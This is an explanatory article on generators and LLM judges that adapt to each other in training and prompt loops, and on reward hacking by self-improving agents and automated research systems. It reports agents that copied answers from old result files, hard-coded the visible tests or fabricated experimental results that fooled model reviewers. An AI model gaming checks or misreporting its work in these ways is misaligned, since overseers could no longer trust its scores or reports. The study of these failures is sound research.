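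## What happens when generator and judge are trained together?

In the debate experiment, the judge stays fixed while the generators learn. Other systems train the judge as well, because a fixed judge has two limits. A generator can learn to exploit it, or can become so good that the judge can no longer distinguish its better answers from its worse ones. A judge that keeps learning might overcome both limits. But if each model learns mainly from the other, the two can drift towards agreement that has little to do with quality. Experiments have produced both outcomes. None found a plan between the two models, so "collusion" here means unplanned mutual adaptation.

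### Agreement with nothing behind it

Such a loop can settle on worthless answers. In an invented example, a generator answers yes-or-no questions and earns 1 point whenever the judge accepts its answer, and the judge accepts every answer. The generator loses c points for the effort of working out the true answer, but loses none for always answering "yes", which is right half the time.

If the judge accepts every answer, an honest generator receives a reward of 1 − c, where c is the penalty for effort, while a generator that guesses receives 1. Guessing therefore earns more whenever c is above zero. Only half of the guesses are correct, which leaves a judge–truth gap of 0.5. A judge rewarded for agreeing with the generator, or just for giving a readable verdict, gains nothing by becoming stricter. Neither side can then increase its reward by changing alone, so the arrangement is stable.

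Now suppose the pipeline scores a share e of the answers against known answers instead, and the generator can't tell which ones. The guesser loses half of those points and earns 1 − e/2, while the honest generator still earns 1 − c. Honesty therefore pays only if

c < e/2.

With checks on 10% of the answers, honest work must take less than 0.05 points' worth of effort, and with checks on 1%, less than 0.005. If a wrong answer on a checked item loses L points instead of one, the condition becomes c < eL/2, so rare checks can still work if the penalty for failing one is large.

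During training, a language model can often learn to produce convincing answers more easily than correct ones.

### Self-rewarding and self-refining models

Many of the newer systems build on *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan and colleagues, 2024), in which one model wrote several answers to a prompt and scored them itself. Preference training then favoured the highest-scoring answer over the lowest-scoring one. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can reinforce the judge's biases, because the judge's own scores supply the labels. According to *EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026), the scoring instructions also stayed the same throughout. A successor, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu and colleagues, 2024), also had the model judge its own judgements. This gives the judging role some training, but the labels still come from the same model.

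Later systems had models write their own tasks too, and some of these systems stopped improving early. R-Zero, for example, rewards an answer for agreeing with the majority of the model's other answers. When Chu and colleagues ran R-Zero and a related system, G-Zero, both peaked in the second round of training and then declined.

In self-refinement, a model writes a draft, criticises it and revises it, often several times, without any change to its weights. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, found that the score and the quality of the work diverged in such a loop. This is probably because each revision keeps what the judge rated well and changes what it rated badly, so the draft fits the judge's preferences more closely each time, whether or not a reader would prefer it.

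The critic's comments may also be less useful than they look. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, replaced a small critic with larger ones while keeping the draft and the revising model the same. A model judge rated the larger critics' comments higher, but the revisions hardly improved on average. They improved substantially when the researchers kept the comments the same and used a larger model to revise.

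### A collapse and a drift

The clearest collapse in a shared training loop occurred in Rentschler and Roberts' mathematics experiment, where the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The generator and judge were the same network, so every update changed the judge's weights. But the updates did not train the network to judge, so any change in its verdicts was a side effect.

Changes in the judge probably did not cause the fall in accuracy. In shorter runs, a judge frozen at its starting weights gave almost the same results as the changing one, so a judge that changes without guidance seems to behave much like a frozen one. Accuracy also rose and then began to fall with frozen judges from two other families, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3.

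Showing the judge correct answers almost entirely prevented the collapse, even when it saw them for only 1% of prompts. This is surprising because, based on the invented example, such rare checks should be a very weak deterrent. The reward formula may explain the result, since the generator's reward was the logarithm of the probability that the judge would answer "yes". If seeing the correct answer lowers that probability from 99% to 0.1%, the reward falls by about 6.9 points, so even a rare check can carry a large penalty. Rentschler and Roberts did not test this explanation, and suggest instead that the known answers anchor the judge's standard of correctness.

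Known answers can also be combined with a judge, with mixed results. For questions about a given text, the same researchers rewarded the model both for matching the known answer exactly and for giving an answer that the judge considered supported by the text. On a separate test of faithfulness to a text, accuracy was 70.4%, compared with 61.8% for exact matching alone. But on the eight kinds of questions used in training, average accuracy was 57.0%, compared with 62.1% for exact matching alone. On one of them it fell to 24.2%, below the untrained model's 33.3%.

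*Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (Batjargal and Tomuro, 2026) reports a different failure. Batjargal and Tomuro trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 311 short Python problems and rewarded its programs for passing unit tests. A second version also learned from its old attempts by practising two tasks, choosing the better of two programs and repairing programs that had failed. Repair was given twenty times as much weight as choosing. In both versions, training changed only a small set of added parameters, called an adapter, and the second version used the same adapter for all its tasks.

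| After five rounds | Unit tests only | With judging and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved on HumanEval (79.6% before training) | 79.6% | 77.1% |
| Distance from the original model (KL divergence) | 0.0024 | 0.0822 |
| Average length of a solution in training | about 180 tokens | 95 tokens |

In the second version, solutions shrank from 185 tokens to 86 by the sixth round. The share of training programs that passed their tests rose from 59% to 70% over the same rounds, so the training pass rate did not reveal a problem. Batjargal and Tomuro suspect that the one-word answers used in judging biased the adapter towards short output. They ran each version only once, and the difference on HumanEval was about four problems out of 164, so they rely more on the drift and the shortening as evidence. The second version also received more updates, which may explain some of its drift.

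The judge cannot have skewed the generator's training here, because its verdicts were never part of the generator's reward. Unit tests supplied both that reward and the labels for the judging task. The problem seems to come from training one small model on several dissimilar tasks, and a reliable outside signal does not prevent it.

### Judges that learn from the loop's own output

J-Zero has three models. One invents tasks, a generator answers them, and a judge scores the answers. The judge is a reward model with 8 billion parameters. The task writer earns reward when the generator scores badly, and the generator earns reward when it scores well. After each round the judge trains on pairs of answers, but nobody asks it which answer is better. The way each answer came about determines the label:

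- In a role pair, the generator's answer ranks above the task writer's answer to the same task, because only the generator has practised answering.
- In a subtask pair, an answer assembled from solved parts ranks above the one that the generator wrote in a single attempt.

Chu and colleagues checked these labels against the verdicts of Claude Opus 4.8, which had no part in the training. Excluding ties, Claude's verdicts matched the labels on 87.9% of role pairs in the first round and about 66% later, when the tasks were harder. For subtask pairs, the match was only 21.1% in the first round, but it passed 50% in the fourth and later reached 70% to 80%. The judge trained on equal numbers of both kinds, so by Claude's verdicts only about 55% of its first-round labels were right. The wrong labels probably didn't ruin the judge because it was already good and each round changed it only a little.

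With a Qwen3-4B generator, the scores kept rising for ten rounds.

| Average score | Before training | Frozen judge | Judge that keeps learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests with checkable answers | 44.9 | 52.7 | 54.4 |
| Open-ended tasks | 9.6 | 16.4 | 20.8 |

The two versions stayed close for three rounds, and then the one with the frozen judge levelled off without collapsing. It still achieved most of the gain on checkable tests. Training the judge made more difference on open-ended tasks. The trained judge also became slightly better in general, with its accuracy on a separate benchmark rising from 92.6% to 94.0%, and from 85.1% to 89.9% on pairs where the better answer has the plainer style. A judge that had only learned to agree with its generator would be unlikely to improve on those pairs.

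J-Zero is less self-contained than the "zero" in its name suggests. Its judge began as an off-the-shelf reward model, already trained on other people's preference data. The researchers also used results from outside the loop to decide when to stop, ending each run when its average score on one of the two groups of benchmarks began to drop. They measured the gains themselves, using two other models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B, to score the open-ended tasks. If those models share preferences with J-Zero's judge, some of the improvement may come from matching those preferences rather than from better answers. The gains were much smaller with a small Llama generator, at 1.9 points on checkable tests and 0.4 on open-ended ones.

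EvoLM keeps the judge frozen and trains the rubric. One Qwen3-8B model writes both the answers and the rubrics, and a small judge with 1.7 billion parameters applies the rubrics to the answers. A rubric earns

0.7 × (score of the preferred answer − score of the other answer) + 0.3 × (1 if its format is valid, otherwise 0).

No person or outside model chooses the preferred answer. In the method that worked best, the preferred answer is the one written by the current generator, and it is paired with an answer from an earlier stage of training.

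This is risky because it assumes that the generator is improving. If the generator has begun to exploit the judge, its newer answers may be worse, and the rubric writer would then learn to reward the exploit. One safeguard may be that the rubric writer is given only the question, so it must specify what a good answer contains before seeing one. The rubrics became much more specific with training. In one mathematics example, 80% of the weight went to a criterion that named the expected result, 144. Criteria with specific expected values rose from 6.9% of the total to 19.3%. A weak judge can check for a number much more reliably than it can assess a proof. Scores in Zhou's self-play loop stopped inflating when the judge solved the problem first, and EvoLM's rubrics may work in a similar way. Both methods have the same weakness, which is that a model that makes the same mistake in the rubric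 and in the answer will accept its own wrong answer.

Li and colleagues report an average of 69.3% on twelve benchmarks, most of which have checkable answers. Training the rubric writer first and then freezing it gave 68.3%. This one-point difference is small, since other settings of the same system averaged between 66.5% and 69.5%, and combining all three of the paper's ways of making pairs gave only 67.8%. The main comparison also leaves out the generator before training, so it ranks the training signals but does not show how much the model gained from any of them.

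The contrast with an ordinary reward model is much larger. A frozen model from the Skywork series was by far the most accurate judge on a fixed test set, at 86.4% compared with 46.0% for EvoLM's rubrics and small judge. Yet the generator trained on its scores averaged only 59.7%. As in Liu and colleagues' experiments, a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers was a poor predictor of how well it would train a generator.

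Kim and colleagues train their critic on scores from another model, which reads the draft, the comment and the revision, and judges whether the comment found a real weakness and whether the revision fixed it. The generator learns to prefer successful revisions over its first drafts. This training raised a Qwen3-8B generator's score on a writing benchmark from 72.3 to 76.7, and a critic that kept adapting did better than one that stopped. The tasks were creative writing and research reports, so there were no known answers to train on or measure against.

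### Judges that have to be right about something else

In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the judge, called the critic, cannot mark an answer down on its opinion alone. It names one thing that is probably wrong, such as a date in a biography or an input on which a program will fail, and an external validator checks the claim. If the error is real, the critic gets 1 point and the generator gets nothing; otherwise the generator gets the point. The critic therefore gains nothing by agreeing with the generator or inventing faults.

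For biographies, the validator was FactScore, a program that compares claims with Wikipedia. RLAC raised the share of correct facts in Qwen3-8B's eight-sentence biographies from 65.3% to 88.9%, using 77,000 checks. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% with 439,000 checks, and training on a fixed reward model reached 72.3%.

Two variants, tested with the smaller Qwen3-4B, separate the effect of the validator from that of updating the critic during training. One replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, and the other kept the validator but froze the critic.

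| Version | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts per biography | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Critic that keeps learning | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

The generator learned nothing useful without a truthful validator. With one, training against a frozen critic produced most of the improvement and a slightly higher FactScore than training against a critic that kept learning. The score was higher partly because the generator wrote fewer facts, while the generator trained against the learning critic wrote more correct facts than before. The generator also learned which facts the frozen critic tended to challenge. Late in training, about 81% of the facts the frozen critic challenged were correct, compared with about 60% for the learning critic.

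The results on code show the same pattern, but more weakly. Over three rounds, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the moving critic's share stayed above 39%. The final scores on HumanEval were 92.1% and 93.3%, a difference of two problems. Wu and colleagues measured the gains on standard code benchmarks and on biographies of 50 people who had not appeared in training. For the biographies, though, FactScore provided both the training signal and the final measurement, so any flaw in it would inflate both.

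*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) evolves the programs around a model without changing the model's weights. Its search keeps an archive of agents, edits their code and builds on the versions that score well. Within each phase of the search, one fixed judge scores all the work. New judges evolve alongside it, and one replaces it only if it does better on held-out examples with known labels, so a new judge can't replace the current one by being generous to the current agents. For mathematical proofs, the labels are grades from human markers, and for scientific papers they are past decisions to accept or reject. When the judge changes, the search deletes the old judge's scores so that it never mixes scores from different judges.

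The evidence that this helps is strongest for programming, where tests measured the result and the evolving code reviewer served only as an additional signal. The best agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search without the reviewer.

Four model reviewers accepted 40.5% of the evolved writer's papers, compared with 21.8% for a writer from a search with a fixed reviewer. One of the four came from the same search as the evolved writer, but the other three also accepted more of the evolved writer's papers. No human reviewers read the papers, so the result may still reflect preferences shared by the models.

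The results for proofs depend on which graders are included. The evolved prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7, ahead of a hand-built system's 4.07. When Iacob and colleagues excluded the grader that came from their own search, the evolved prover scored 4.03 and the hand-built system 4.08. The apparent lead came entirely from the grader that had evolved alongside the prover. Neither difference means much, given standard errors of about 0.4 points, but the shift is in the direction that co-adaptation would produce.

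Known labels also protect only against the errors they cover. A paper reviewer from the comparison search, chosen for its agreement with past decisions, accepted machine-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. The researchers corrected this in their own search by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting machine-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and still matched 80% of past decisions. This correction assumes that those papers deserved rejection, which nobody checked.

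### Does an outside signal explain which loops hold?

*Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fits poorly with the obvious hypothesis that a loop holds if something outside it tells the judge what is true, and collapses otherwise. It used a single 3-billion-parameter model to write questions, answer them and judge the answers. The judge earned its reward only for format, with full marks for giving exactly one readable score. This makes it nearly the same as the judge in the invented example, which has no reason to be strict. Yet the model improved for more than 250 training steps, and its average on 22 benchmarks rose from 55.3% to 59.9%.

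The judge's instructions probably helped. They required it to reason before scoring and to give at most 3 points out of 10 to any answer with a factual or logical error. Part of the gain may also come from better formatting, because the benchmarks counted only answers inside certain tags and the training rewarded using those tags correctly. Without training for the judging role, the average was 57.2%. Training on format is very unlikely to have taught the judge what is true, but it made the judge's scores readable more often. When a score was unreadable, the generator had received a neutral reward.

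| System | What trains the judge or rubric writer | Outside information during training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentschler and Roberts, shared weights | Nothing aimed at judging | None | Accuracy rose, then collapsed |
| The same, with known answers | Nothing aimed at judging | Correct answers on 1% or 10% of prompts | Nearly stable or stable |
| Batjargal and Tomuro | Pairs labelled by unit tests | Unit tests | Drift and shorter programs |
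| Multi-Agent Evolve | Format of its verdicts | None on correctness | Gains for over 250 steps |
| EvoLM | Newer answers over older ones | None on correctness | Best average among the methods compared |
| J-Zero | Pairs ordered by how they arose | A judge already trained on preferences | Gains for ten rounds |
| RLAC | Errors that a validator confirms | Wikipedia or program tests | Gains, lost with random verdicts |
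| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Selection on known labels | Human decisions and grades, program tests | Clear gains on code, less certain elsewhere |

An outside signal is not enough to prevent drift, since the code model drifted even though unit tests supplied its reward. Some loops without an outside signal also did not collapse. But the systems in the table differ in size, task and length of training, and the researchers who built each system also measured its results. Experiments that change only the signal are better evidence.

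Three experiments replaced the judge's verdicts, and all three favour the hypothesis. Grading against known answers stopped the collapse in Rentschler and Roberts' loop, and random verdicts removed the gains from RLAC. In Zhou's self-play experiment, the inflation disappeared when the reward came from correct answers. The RLAC result is the least direct evidence, because random verdicts give the generator nothing to exploit. It shows that the generator needs a truthful signal to improve, but not what the generator does with a judge it can persuade.

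J-Zero and EvoLM held up without known answers, but both had some protection against flattery. In J-Zero, the label depends on how the answers were produced, so a generator cannot change which answer in a pair counts as better by writing more persuasively. EvoLM's rubric writer states its criteria before it sees an answer. The labels can be wrong in both cases, but the judge's opinion of the answers does not decide them. Multi-Agent Evolve has no such protection, which makes it the hardest case for any version of the hypothesis.

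Training may also have stopped before a collapse could appear. In the loop that eventually collapsed, accuracy fell only when the researchers kept training far beyond the point where it had levelled off. J-Zero's generator trained for 150 steps and EvoLM's for 500. Chen and colleagues describe stable training over their 250 steps, but a run that ends while the scores are still good doesn't rule out a later collapse.

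## Where does this appear in self-improving agents and automated research?

A pipeline can adapt to its judge without training any model. Developers now let one model rewrite another's prompt and keep the version that scores best, and some let an agent rewrite its own code in the same way. Automated research systems write whole papers, which another model reviews. Studies of these pipelines are less controlled than the training experiments, several use a program instead of a model to do the scoring, and none reports a judge that knowingly cooperated.

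### One cycle of prompt optimisation

A team might use automatic prompt optimisation on a generator prompted to find contract clauses that break company policy. In each cycle, a script runs the generator on a set of example contracts, and a judge marks each answer. Another model, the optimiser, reads the failures and proposes a change to the prompt, such as a new rule about automatic renewals. The script then runs the generator again with the edited prompt. If the marks improve, the script keeps the edit and the next cycle builds on it. Otherwise, it restores the old prompt.

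The generator's weights never change, but the edits accumulate much as updates do in training. If the judge overrates a certain phrase, an instruction to use it will pass the comparison, and the phrase will appear in every later answer.

### Failures in production

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running such loops in commercial contract analysis, legal compliance and code review. It is one engineer's account of internal systems that outsiders cannot inspect. All the models came from a single unnamed family, the ten test suites had between 9 and 100 cases each, and each pass rate comes from one run.

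Wahi counts eleven kinds of failure in four classes, although the published list has twelve entries.

| Where the error arose | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4 | It gave 4 out of 5 to code that exposed production credentials and silently discarded errors, and praised the error handling as defensive. |
| The scoring software | 3 | A script expected one format and crashed when correct answers arrived in another. |
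| The reference answers | 2 | A data-import bug labelled some clauses that broke the rules as compliant. |
| Reward hacking | 3 | Agents found old result files and copied the expected answers from them. |

In an early loop that tuned a judge of code quality, an optimiser rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings, from 1 to 5, closer to reference scores. One rewrite replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without any ratings, and the scoring software silently filled in a 3 for every quality. The original judge had been generous, giving many 4s and 5s, so a constant 3 was closer to the reference scores. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the script promoted the broken prompt as the best version. A person discovered the fault in an audit. The search would have kept any change that lowered the error, so this could happen without either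 model misjudging anything.

The import bug did more damage. The generator had correctly reported that a contract lacked mandatory tax clauses, but the faulty label made the report look wrong, so the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the prompt.

The clearest adaptation was to a judge that compared the generator's explanations with a reference explanation and gave great weight to certain terms. The optimiser instructed the generator to begin every explanation with a standard preamble full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the generator became no more precise at finding defects. The suites that scored explanations had at most 19 cases each, so the increase probably comes from about a dozen answers at most.

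Agents that could read old result files scored 47 out of 47 on a contract suite. Agents given the same instructions in a clean environment without file access scored 68.1%. A faulty test case exposed the cheating by accident. It required the agent to report a single full stop as a serious violation, which no honest reading of the contract would produce. Wahi now plants such impossible cases deliberately, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

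### Rewriting the judge's rubric

Wahi also tried to repair the code-quality judge by rewriting its instructions. The judge initially matched the reference score on 46.3% of 54 code repositories. Four rounds of tighter definitions, score caps and extra checking steps left agreement between 42.6% and 46.3%. In the last round, Wahi kept the rubric but required the explanation before the score, and agreement rose to 51.9%. A model writes its output in order, so a score written first cannot draw on the explanation, and the explanation then tends to justify the score.

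Wahi concludes that restricting what a judge can do works better than advising it. The result only weakly supports that conclusion. In repositories, agreement was 25 at the start, 23 before the last round and 28 after it. Engineers had scored only 15 of the 54 repositories, and a model tuned to match the engineers had labelled the rest.

An optimiser can also improve a judge's rubric if it has real outcomes to work from. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, using simulated customer-service tasks in which a program checks the final state of a database. Their optimiser revised the rubric to match the program's verdicts, and they then tested the fixed rubric on other tasks. One model with 7 billion parameters served as both agent and judge. The false-positive rate was 11.5% with the new rubric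 and 17.3% with a generic one. That is a reduction of a third, although the paper describes it as roughly half, and the difference comes from three task attempts. Overall agreement with the program did not improve significantly (p = 0.248).

### Checks that the judge cannot overrule

After these failures, Wahi divided the work so that no model could both propose a change and apply it. One model diagnoses the failures, a second drafts an edit, and a third reviews it. A coordinating agent holds all the tools and applies the edit, but only if it satisfies

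M = 1 and T = 1,

where M is 1 if the edit passes a set of fixed checks and T is 1 if the reviewing model approves it. The coordinator then reruns the tests and keeps the edit only if

R(new prompt) ≥ R(old prompt),

where R is the pass rate. If M is 0, the edit fails whatever the reviewing model thinks of it.

The fixed checks limit the number of changes and added examples, search for text that would tell the generator to read files or run commands, and confirm that the prompt still works and specifies the same output format. They use almost no compute. In one recorded run, the three models used about 15,000 tokens and the tests used about 45 million.

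Over roughly fifty cycles, Wahi logged 13 rejections or reversals. In six of them, the reviewing model had approved an edit that then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. This is good evidence that a model cannot reliably predict an edit's effect by reading it. The total of 13 probably overstates the harm prevented. The two edits rejected for adding too many examples came from a mismatch between the optimiser's instructions and the check's limits. Another entry is the placeholder incident, which Wahi says a person caught after the script had promoted the prompt.

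The scheme also has a gap where its tests rely on a judge, as they do for free-form contract work. An edit that gets the generator to use terms the judge rewards can pass every format check and raise R in a way the scheme counts as honest. Held-out cases marked by the same judge would not reveal the problem, because the terms would earn marks there too. In Wahi's best test of generalisation, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points, or two cases, on 19 held-out cases.

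The reviewing model has the same weaknesses as any other judge. The optimiser may revise a rejected edit up to three times, and it retains the earlier objections. Wahi concedes that an edit accepted on the third attempt may simply suit the reviewer better.

### Weights, selection and prompts compared

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), a second paper by the same engineer, examines whether reward hacking works differently in prompts than in training or best-of-N selection. It uses mathematical analysis and a calculated example, and reports no new experiments on language models. Its main example from a real prompt loop is the rise from 23.1% to 80.0%, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence.

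The comparison starts with how far each method can move a generator from its original behaviour. For best-of-N selection there is a known limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N.

Choosing among 16 candidates limits the divergence to 1.84, and choosing among 1,000 limits it to 5.91. Capping the length of a prompt puts no comparable limit on behaviour. In a hypothetical example, one in 1,000 of a generator's answers uses the preamble that its judge scores highest. A set of 16 candidates would include such an answer for only 1.6% of questions. Adding one line to the prompt might raise the preamble's use to 95%, a divergence of at least 6.36, which is more than choosing among 1,000 candidates could produce.

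A larger move is not always more harmful, though. If the judge overrates every answer by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly, so even a large move from selection does no harm. But if it overrates a flaw that is already common, a small move may do harm. Wahi therefore argues that no universal ranking of the three methods is possible without knowing where the judge errs.

Defences used in training also transfer imperfectly to prompt editing. A training penalty on divergence directly limits changes in behaviour, while a cap on prompt edits restricts only the text. But a person can read an edited prompt and restore the previous version, which is much harder with a change to the weights. In the wording case, a reader would probably have noticed the stuffed preamble at once.

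### When a program does the scoring

An agent can find ways around a fixed check, even though flattery has no effect on it. Batjargal and Tomuro's code model drifted even though unit tests supplied its reward. They cite *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper in which 73.8% of GPU-kernel runs improved their score without a matching gain on held-out evaluation. (A GPU kernel is a small program that performs one calculation on a graphics chip.) Software, not a language model, scored those runs by executing the code and measuring the result, so the figure is not direct evidence about model judges.

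The study covered three frontier models and thousands of runs. It counted a run as reward hacking if the visible score improved and the hidden one did not. On a second benchmark, of algorithm design, the rate was 46.8%. The share of runs with reward hacking rose from 26.4% after 10 steps of optimisation to 57.8% after 100. The definition is broad, so these figures may include legitimate improvements that failed to carry over to the hidden score. Having the agents criticise their own work lowered the rate by about 17 to 19 percentage points in some kernel experiments, but it had no consistent effect on algorithm design and raised the rate in some settings.

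*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark by the same researchers, shows how selection by score can discard better work. Agents wrote 30 large programs, such as databases and compilers. They could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features. In one run, an agent first wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later wrote a lookup table that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored results. The search selected the table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

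Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, features worked alone but failed when combined. Showing the agents harder tests narrowed the gap between visible and hidden pass rates from 35 to 9 points for a database but widened it by 25 points for the compiler.

Keeping the deciding tests hidden may help more. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a system called AIDE² for eight days, during which one agent proposed 99 rewrites of a research agent's code. The research agent saw public scores while it worked on its tasks, but the system kept a rewrite only if the agent's solutions scored better on private data, and it kept seven.

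The researchers then measured reward hacking on GPU kernels, which had not been among the selection tasks. Agents optimised each kernel for speed in isolation, and the researchers inserted the kernels into real training programs to see how much of the speed-up remained. The original agent hacked 21 of the 38 test pairs (55%), and the final agent hacked 12 (32%). An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years hacked 39%.

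This is encouraging, but the experiment had no comparison run in which visible scores decided which rewrites to keep. The drop may come from the hidden tests, from better search, or from an added instruction that reminded the model that private data would decide its score. The search also included a rule against choosing lucky high scores, but a later replay showed that the rule had never changed a choice.

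### The AI Scientist and its reviewer

No test suite can show whether a research paper is good. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that proposes machine-learning research ideas, discards those too close to published work, writes and runs code, and drafts the paper. During the experiments, models compare partial results and choose which to develop further.

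An Automated Reviewer then grades the paper. OpenAI's o4-mini writes five reviews following a leading conference's guidelines, then combines them into a decision in a further call. The researchers used these grades to compare versions of their own system. Papers scored higher when newer models wrote them and when the system could run more experiments.

The reviewer was tested against the ICLR conference's decisions on papers written by people. The figures for human consistency came from an experiment at another conference, NeurIPS, where two committees judged the same submissions. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of two rates, the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects.

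| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Rejected papers it would accept | Accepted papers it would reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| Automated Reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | 69% | 45% | 17% |
| Automated Reviewer, papers from 2025 | 66% | 52% | 17% |

The papers from 2025 are the cleaner test, because o4-mini cannot have learned their outcomes in training. The Automated Reviewer's balanced accuracy on them matches the human figure, but it accepted about half of the papers that the conference rejected, while people turned down about half of the papers that the other committee accepted. At a conference that accepts 32% of submissions, a reviewer with the Automated Reviewer's 2025 error rates would accept about 62%, and fewer than half of those would be papers that the conference had accepted. False acceptances are the more serious error for a system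 whose papers mostly fall short of the standard.

A reviewer that is equally lenient with every version can still rank them correctly. The comparison fails if leniency varies by version, for instance if newer models write smoother prose and the reviewer scores such prose higher. The validation used papers written by people, so it cannot rule this out. The system also used OpenAI models for ideas and writing, so a bias toward models from the same family could add to the scores. The rising scores are therefore stronger evidence that the papers improved by o4-mini's standards than that the science improved.

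Human reviewers provided a small independent check. With the organisers' consent, the researchers submitted three AI-generated papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop that accepts about 70% of submissions. They picked promising outputs by hand at each stage but did not edit the papers. Reviewers knew that some submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold. The researchers withdrew it as planned, but the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it otherwise. The other two fell short, and the researchers judged none of the three good enough for the main conference.

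The result shows that a paper from such a system could satisfy reviewers outside the system. Three hand-picked papers are too few to show whether the Automated Reviewer's grades predict those of human reviewers. The models involved date from 2025 or earlier, so the workshop result is a poor guide to what current systems can write.

### Choosing the experiment with the best score

Selecting which experiments to report can distort a paper before any reviewer sees it. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested the second version of The AI Scientist and a similar system, Agent Laboratory, on an invented classification task that could not have appeared in their training data. In both systems, the component that selects experiments could see results on the test set, and it favoured experiments with high test scores even when their training or validation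 results were weak.

The effect is the same as in best-of-N selection. If ten versions of a method are equally good and their test scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best will look about 1.5 points better than it is. A paper that presents only this version reports a false improvement, even though its scores are real measurements.

The researchers found that neither system used test data during training, and neither seemed to choose metrics to make its results look better. But both sometimes created their own data or used only part of the data supplied, without saying so in the paper.

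### Papers with invented results

Model reviewers face a harder test when the generator is trying to deceive them. In *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 ran no experiments and wrote machine-learning papers with invented results. The researchers gave it five tactics for presenting a paper's claims and tested them individually and in combination. Three other OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, reviewed the papers, and their average score decided each paper's outcome.

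The researchers set the pass marks using 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025. At the stricter mark, the panel accepted about the same share of real papers as the conference did, 31.7%. The researchers estimated that papers above the lower mark had at least an even chance of being accepted by the conference.

With the most successful tactic, the panel accepted 67.0% of the invented papers at the stricter mark and 82.0% at the lower one. With the least successful tactic, it accepted 32.0% and 49.0%. The panel therefore treated papers with no research behind them at least as favourably as real submissions.

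At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern in 31% to 52% of the papers, depending on the tactic, and o3 raised most of these concerns. When o3 raised a concern, it still gave the paper a passing score in 26% to 52% of cases. For o4-mini, the share was 50% to 100%, but it rarely raised concerns, so these percentages are based on few papers. GPT-5, which had written the papers, also classified whether each review contained a concern, and its mistakes could affect all of these figures.

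A review form with separate fields may explain part of the contradiction. The model can note a suspicion in one field and then score the paper on its apparent contribution and clarity, because nothing requires the suspicion to lower the score. Jiang and colleagues suggest requiring a senior reviewer's approval before a flagged paper is accepted, which would work like Wahi's fixed checks.

Asking the reviewers to look for fabrication did not solve the problem. On a set of 100 papers, half of them real, the share with at least one concern rose from 57% to 86%. But acceptance at the stricter threshold also rose, from 28% to 44%. When the models only had to detect fabrication, without writing a review, o3 flagged 98% of the invented papers and 84% of the real ones. Its overall accuracy was 57%, little better than guessing.

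The experiment shows that the reviewers judged poorly, but it cannot separate out any effect of collusion. GPT-5 received no feedback from the reviewers and did not train on their scores, so it could not adapt to them. The researchers also excluded any hidden arrangement between writer and reviewers. All four models came from OpenAI, so the acceptance rates may partly reflect a preference for writing by related models, but no reviewer from another company judged the same papers for comparison.

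The reviewers also saw only the text. Luo and colleagues tested how much this matters by having a language model check the output of automated research systems for methodological faults. The model was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, and 74% of the time when also given the system's logs and code. Requiring these records would also make invented results harder to pass off, because a generator that had run no experiments would have to fabricate consistent logs and working code.
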